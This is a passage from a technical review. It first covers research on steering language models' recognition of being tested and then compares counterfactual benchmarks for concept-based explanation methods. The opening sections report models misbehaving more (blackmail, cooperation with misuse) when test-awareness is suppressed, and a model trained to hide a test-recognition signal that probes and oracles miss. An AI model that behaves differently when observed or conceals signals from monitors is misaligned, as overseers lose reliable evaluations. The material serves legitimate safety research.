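Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so Anthropic repeated the honeypot test with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did, and they caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the size of the edit doesn't fully explain the chosen features' effect. The evidence is weaker for the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those to the same length.

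A vector might also combine recognition of a test with something else, such as a disposition to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompts and feature labels don't refer to good or bad behaviour. But in the model's training data, ethical behaviour could correlate with signs of a test, just as gender correlates with profession in the biographies. Anthropic also acknowledges that the edit may simply have impaired the model's reasoning in the scenario with the incriminating files.

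The model's own words could also be responsible, because once it has written that a scenario looks like a test, that sentence influences everything it writes afterwards. An edit that stops the model from writing the sentence could therefore change its behaviour even if recognition has no other effect. Editing the written reasoning directly is the clearest way to separate the two explanations. According to Donnelly and colleagues, such edits changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another.

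Anthropic also tested whether the features predicted misbehaviour in unedited responses. It took ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain little of the natural variation between responses, even if subtracting them can change the model's behaviour.

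Training a model to behave differently in tests allows a clearer check, because researchers then know what the edit should do. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. As Donnelly and colleagues describe the study, the model learned to add type hints, which are notes saying what kind of data the code expects, to Python code in tests but not in real use. Shifting its vectors towards real use reduced the type hints. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a vector that also encodes ethical behaviour can't easily explain this result. But the model had been trained to connect type hints with tests, and an ordinary model's behaviour may depend much less on recognising a test.

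### Later models

In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with different controls, made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. All the edits had the same strength setting, a tenth of the average vector length at the model's middle layer.

Only the vector that contrasts testing with conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour, and it did so only in audits, where another model plays the user and tries to provoke misconduct. The edited model misbehaved more often than the unedited Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. A vector made from the prompts of Hua and colleagues had a much smaller effect. In tests of research sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed close to zero whichever vector Anthropic used.

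The increase was largest for cooperation with users or instructions that had harmful aims. Anthropic points out that the model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test, in real use as well as in tests. If so, the edit removes a normal safeguard, and its effect doesn't show that the model would behave worse outside a test.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar results from an experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. All three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but the edited model still misbehaved less often than unedited Opus 4.6. One vector came from a contrast between agents that behave differently when observed and agents that don't. Its prompts do refer to behaviour, so Anthropic's argument for its 2025 vectors doesn't apply to this one.

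Results from other developers' models are less consistent. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem found that shifting vectors away from test awareness doubled how often Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks, but the effects differed between models. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on the open-weight model GLM-5 in a blackmail scenario. gentic.news reports that unrelated vectors, such as one about objects placed on a shelf, could change the rate of blackmail as much as vectors about testing. Experiments therefore need many unrelated vectors as controls to measure how widely their effects vary, and the effect of a testing vector should fall outside that range.

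### Checking whether the recognition is gone

If an edit meant to suppress a model's recognition of a test doesn't change its behaviour, the model may still have recognised the test. Anthropic checked this for Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. The edit almost eliminated mentions of being tested in the blackmail scenario, but the oracle still detected recognition in a fairly large share of responses. That share is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic counted a response if the oracle's answer for any of 50 tokens suggested a test. If the oracle wrongly suggested a test for 2% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 64% of responses in which the model hadn't recognised the test.

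To test such tools, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. When a prompt identified the model as one that follows this rule, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. On a set of harmful requests, adding a statement that the conversation was an evaluation raised the symbol's rate of appearance from 5.0% to 94.3%.

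They then tried to predict the symbol from the vectors that came before it, using ten linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates vectors into likely words. None consistently did better than chance. The researchers had fitted all the tools to the original Qwen model, so changes to the vectors from the extra training may explain part of the failure. Even so, the result weakens the evidence from Opus 4.6, where an activation oracle was the only check on whether the edit had removed unspoken recognition.

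## How representation edits compare with edited texts as explanations

A benchmark for explanation methods pairs texts with counterfactuals to measure a concept's effect on a classifier. Each method is given only the original text, and its estimate of the effect is judged by how close it comes to the measured effect.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

For one text and one change of concept, let $y=f(x')-f(x)$ be the measured effect and $m$ the estimate. Both vectors have one entry per class. Abraham and colleagues compare them in three ways:

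$$d_{\text{direction}}=1-\frac{y\cdot m}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert},\qquad d_{\text{size}}=\big|\,\lVert y\rVert-\lVert m\rVert\,\big|,\qquad d_{L2}=\lVert y-m\rVert .$$

The first is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two effects point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The second compares only their sizes, and the third reflects both direction and size. Toker and colleagues average the three into a single error distance, where 0 is perfect.

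Some methods give importance scores on a scale of their own, so their distance from the measured effect means little. Gat and colleagues therefore proposed order-faithfulness, which requires a method to rank one change above another exactly when its true effect is larger. Toker and colleagues turned this condition into a score. For two changes to the same text, it is the share of classes $k$ for which

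$$\operatorname{sign}\big(y^{(1)}_k-y^{(2)}_k\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(m^{(1)}_k-m^{(2)}_k\big).$$

A perfect method scores 1, and random signs would agree about half the time.

Suppose a classifier gives probabilities for negative, neutral and positive sentiment, in that order:

| Change | Measured effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Food from good to bad | (+0.4, 0, −0.4) | (+0.2, 0, −0.2) |
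| Service from good to bad | (+0.1, +0.1, −0.2) | (+0.1, +0.2, −0.3) |

The estimate for food has the right direction but half the size. Its direction error is 0 and its other two errors are 0.28 each, so the error distance is 0.19. The order is scored from the first row minus the second, which is (+0.3, −0.1, −0.2) for the measured effects and (+0.1, −0.2, +0.1) for the estimates. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. They differ for the last class, where the estimates wrongly make service matter more than food.

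### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to change the food, service, ambiance or noise in a review to good, bad or not mentioned, and to leave everything else alone. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes the same review with a friendly waiter. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a rating from one to five stars. The finished dataset has 15,089 texts, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the aspect's label.

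An explanation of a classifier should be judged against the classifier's response to an edit, not readers' response. When edits changed the described service from bad to good, readers' ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, but the rating predicted by a BERT classifier rose by 1.42. A good explanation of that classifier should therefore put the effect at 1.42 stars.

The table gives the errors for this BERT classifier. Matching again substitutes another real review. S-Learner is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels.

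| Method | Direction | Size | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

INLP estimated the direction of the effects about as well as matching, but its error in estimating their size was larger than that of random effects. One would expect this from a method that can only remove a concept. If a review praises the food, removing the information about food lowers the predicted rating, as a change to bad food would, but by less. If a review doesn't mention food, there is little to remove, although adding praise or criticism of the food would have large and opposite effects. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that INLP and CausaLM suit only changes to "not mentioned". Matching also had more information, because it used the target value and the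 predicted labels of the other aspects. The regression method of Lemberger and Saillenfest, which can set a value, later beat matching on size but not on direction.

INLP's success with direction didn't extend to every model. Its direction error was 0.58 for RoBERTa but 1.00 for GPT-2, the same as for random effects. For an LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM had a direction error of 1.00 and errors of 0.76 on both other measures. These three errors are consistent only if CausaLM's estimates were practically zero, so 0.76 is the L2 error of always predicting no effect. INLP did slightly worse than this on the same network, with an L2 error of 0.79.

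CEBaB was a harder test for CausaLM than the original experiments. Feder and colleagues designed the method to estimate averages over many texts, while CEBaB scores single texts. Abraham and colleagues also gave the adversary a weight of 0.1 instead of the original 1, which may have left more of the concept in place. Abraham and colleagues suspect that INLP did better because it edits the classifier under study.

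### A stand-in with a place for each concept

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* also trains a second model, but to predict how the original classifier would respond to counterfactual texts. The second model starts as a copy of the original. In one version, each concept has its own part of a hidden vector. For BERT, each part is 192 of the 768 entries of one vector at layer 10.

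Take a review A that complains about a rude waiter, an edited version A′ with a friendly waiter, and any other review B that praises the service. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run B through the stand-in and copy the part of the vector reserved for service.
2. Run A through the stand-in, but overwrite its service part with the copy from B.
3. Adjust the stand-in so that its output is closer to the original classifier's output for A′.

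Only the part copied from B indicates that the service should now be good, so the stand-in has to learn to keep information about service in that part. It also learns to match the original classifier on unedited reviews. Explaining a new review then requires only a review such as B with the desired value, not a counterfactual text. A second version of the method skips the swap and instead adds to the input a special token that names the change.

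When trained on human-edited pairs, the version with swapped parts had an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Its direction error was 0.36 and its size error was 0.27. The extra texts alone don't explain the improvement, because adding them to S-Learner's training data lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73. The quality of the texts also matters, since the version with the special token had an L2 error of 0.45 with edited reviews but 0.63 when real reviews replaced them.

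Having GPT-3 rewrite the reviews was about as accurate as using the stand-in with swapped parts. For GPT-2, the L2 error was 0.43 with GPT-3's rewrites and 0.41 with the stand-in. For the LSTM, it was 0.49 with the rewrites and 0.54 with the stand-in.

A stand-in can predict what the original classifier would do without working the same way. Training forces information about service into one part of the stand-in's vector, but the original may spread it over the whole vector or several layers. The swap is therefore weak evidence of which of the original's representations matter. The paper proposes using the stand-in instead of the original. The stand-in classified reviews about as well, and its explanations were better for its own predictions than for the original's. For the LSTM, the L2 error was 0.42 when explaining the stand-in and 0.54 when explaining the original.

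### Rewriting and matching

Gat and colleagues object to training a separate stand-in for each model to be explained. A counterfactual text works for any model, since it only requires running the model on the text. They compared several ways to obtain such texts, using the reviews in CEBaB and five classifiers: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two Llama 2 models.

For rewriting, they prompted ChatGPT with or without examples, and they also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on human edits. For matching, they trained an encoder to place a review close to suitable substitutes, which were ChatGPT's rewrites of it with the desired change and real reviews that matched it on every other aspect. The encoder also learned to keep the review away from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect and from real reviews that differed on other aspects.

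The table gives the average of the three errors over the five classifiers, using either one substitute text per review or the average over ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
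| Matching, encoder trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly best. Among the matching methods, averaging over several reviews mattered about as much as choosing a good match, since averaging ten random reviews with the target value gave a lower error than using one review matched on its predicted aspects.

Gat and colleagues also proved that an unobserved confounder can mislead any method that uses only observed data. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals, however, are always order-faithful if the approximate texts give the same predictions, on average, as the true counterfactuals. Whether a language model's rewrites meet this condition is an empirical question that CEBaB can't fully settle, because its own counterfactuals are edits by people who had instructions much like the language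 model's. T5 ranked first, but it was trained on edits from the same collection, so it may have learned the crowdworkers' habits as well as the effects of the concepts.

### Texts generated from known causes

LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, doesn't rely on human editors. Its creators wrote down equations that determine the concepts in each text, then had GPT-4o write the text. There are three collections:

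- posts on a medical forum, from which a model predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza;
- personal statements by job applicants, from which it predicts the applicant's quality;
- interviews with nurses, from which it predicts whether they experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work.

The forum posts have the simplest causal graph. The disease influences seven symptoms, each of which is absent, mild or strong (0, 1 or 2). Sensitivity to light and nasal congestion also influence headache:

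$$\text{headache}=\operatorname{round}\big(0.7\,M+0.4\,S+0.3\,L+0.3\,N+\varepsilon\big),$$

with results below 0 or above 2 set to the nearest limit. $M$ is 1 for migraine, $S$ is 1 for sinusitis, $L$ and $N$ are the strengths of light sensitivity and congestion, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Suppose a patient has migraine, strong light sensitivity, no congestion and noise of 0.3. The sum is 1.6, so the headache is strong. Setting light sensitivity to absent and keeping the noise lowers the sum to 1.0, so the counterfactual patient has only a mild headache.

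GPT-4o writes each original text from the values of all the concepts, an outline and a few invented facts about the writer, such as a hobby. In the medical collection, the outlines come from real forum posts. GPT-4o writes the counterfactual from the recomputed values and the same outline and facts. It always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't contribute to the difference between the two texts. The test sets contain 3,247 pairs, and the texts average more than 300 words. Human readers rated how plausible it was that the same person would have written the second text in a parallel world, and the average rating was 4.44 out of 5.

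Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them. The eight explanation methods were rewriting by Gemini, five kinds of matching, LEACE, and ConceptSHAP. They tested ConceptSHAP only on average effects. Each matching method averaged over three texts.

They ran LEACE only on the medical posts, and only on the three trained models because it needs access to the vectors. In their summary for these posts, LEACE has an error distance of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46, compared with 0.67 and 0.36 for rewriting, but the averages for rewriting also include Llama and GPT-4o. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three models that every method explained.

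| Method | Error, all data | Order, all data | Error, medical, three models | Order, medical, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Matching, untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
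| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On the same models, LEACE has a somewhat larger error than rewriting and almost the same order score. Neither method orders the effects better than random signs would. The gap in error comes entirely from Qwen, where the error is 0.87 for LEACE and 0.59 for rewriting. The two methods have nearly equal errors on DeBERTa, and LEACE has the lower error on T5 (0.46 against 0.54).

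LEACE did better on averages. Seven symptoms give 21 pairs for each model, or 63 across the three models. LEACE correctly ranked the two symptoms by average importance in 39 pairs, compared with 27 for rewriting, 54 for matching with the trained encoder, and about 32 expected from guessing. This fits the earlier finding that group averages are safer to report than effects on single texts, although 39 out of 63 is modest.

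### Why the ranking changed

Rewriting did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues' explanation is that CEBaB rewards imitating human edits, which language models do well, whereas LIBERTy's texts follow equations that the models don't have access to. A model that removes a patient's sensitivity to light therefore has no way to tell that her headache should also become milder.

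The results for the three collections don't fit this explanation well. Rewriting did best on the interviews, with an error of 0.47, although changing a nurse's age or race there affects several other concepts. It did worst on the medical posts, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other concepts. The form of the texts may matter more. In an interview, each fact answers a direct question, so one edit is often enough. Someone writing a forum post may describe dizziness as feeling off-balance and mention it again two paragraphs later, and an edit that misses the second mention leaves the symptom in the text.

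The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues told Gemini in the prompt which concepts to hold fixed and which could change as a consequence. In their comparison on the personal statements, a prompt that only listed all the concepts did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57.

The success of matching with a trained encoder is also hard to explain. An encoder trained to predict the disease should place posts with the same predicted disease close together, so the closest match should get almost the same prediction as the original, and the estimated effect should be near zero. This may have happened on CEBaB, where matching with an encoder trained to predict stars did no better than choosing at random. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task gives more meaningful neighbours, but this doesn't explain why the method failed on CEBaB's reviews.

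The encoder's advantage also depends on the model being explained. The encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same label, and its error was 0.16 for the explained DeBERTa, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, matching on concept probabilities was nearly as good, with an error of 0.52. The encoder's average error of 0.34 is therefore probably too low an estimate for a very different model.

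Some of the order scores are weak evidence about the methods. In the interviews, Llama's predictions shifted by about the same small amount whichever concept changed, so there was almost no order to recover, and every matching method scored between 0.50 and 0.56. On the medical posts, rewriting scored only 0.10 for Llama, far below what random signs would score. Ties probably explain this. If two rewrites leave a prediction unchanged, their estimated difference is zero, which doesn't match the sign of any real difference.

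### When removal answers the question

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on the medical posts because a symptom can be absent. A patient who isn't dizzy doesn't mention dizziness, so removing information about it comes close to the change being studied.

A change from one occupation to another has no such neutral end point. Removing the occupation from a nurse's vector doesn't produce a surgeon's vector, and the result is the same whether the question is about a surgeon or a teacher. The same problem arises with departments in the nurse interviews. In LIBERTy's equations, moving a nurse from intensive care to family practice lowers the underlying risk score by 0.5, and moving her to the emergency department raises it by 1. Removal gives one estimate for both moves, so it must be wrong about at least one. Methods that set a value, such as AlterRep, the regression method or optimal transport,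 could give two different estimates, but none is among the eight methods in LIBERTy.

Even for symptoms, the fit is only approximate, because LEACE moves a vector to a weighted average of its counterfactuals rather than to the one without the symptom. According to the equations, dizziness is absent in about two thirds of the posts. If mild and strong dizziness count as one value and the groups differ only in their means, LEACE moves a dizzy patient's vector about two thirds of the way to "not dizzy", and the vector of a patient who isn't dizzy a third of the way towards dizziness. It also can't represent a change from mild to strong, so any such changes in the test count against it for the same reason as a change of department.

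Correlated symptoms are probably a larger problem, as correlated professions were in the biographies. Influenza causes fever, weakness and congestion together, so LEACE's edit for each symptom also removes part of the evidence for influenza, whereas the counterfactual text changes only that symptom and its consequences. LEACE's estimated effects for the three symptoms therefore become more alike and harder to rank.

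### Is a text a fair standard for an edited layer?

One objection to LIBERTy is that its texts and equations are artificial. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation concerns the model, not the world, so the equations only have to produce precise changes that the model can respond to. This is a good answer for methods that predict a model's response to a different text, but it is less convincing for a method that is meant to show what a model does with the information in one layer.

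A correct edit to a layer can differ from a counterfactual text because the text also includes consequences of the change, such as the milder headache. In the medical posts, this difference affects only two symptoms, so it can't account for most of LEACE's error.

The edit's position in the model also matters. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE to the average of a text's token vectors, and by that point the model may already have inferred a diagnosis from the symptoms.

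The measured effect also includes wording changes unrelated to the concept. In one published pair, a psychiatric technician describes her symptoms, and the counterfactual removes a slight general weakness. GPT-4o rewrote the whole post and added that she finds fulfilment in helping patients develop coping mechanisms. If that sentence affects the classifier, its effect is counted as part of the "true" effect of weakness, even though no edit to the information about weakness could reproduce it.

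Counterfactual texts are therefore a fair standard for judging claims about how a classifier would respond to a different text. By this standard, INLP, CausaLM and LEACE have mostly done poorly on single texts. Neither benchmark can test a claim about what a particular layer contributes.

Testing a claim about a layer requires a network where a concept's location is known in advance. The stand-in models from *Causal Proxy Models* nearly meet this requirement, because their training pushes each concept into a known part of one vector. If that training succeeds, erasing the concept of service from the vector should have about the same effect as neutralising the part reserved for it, and should not change the parts for food, ambiance and noise.
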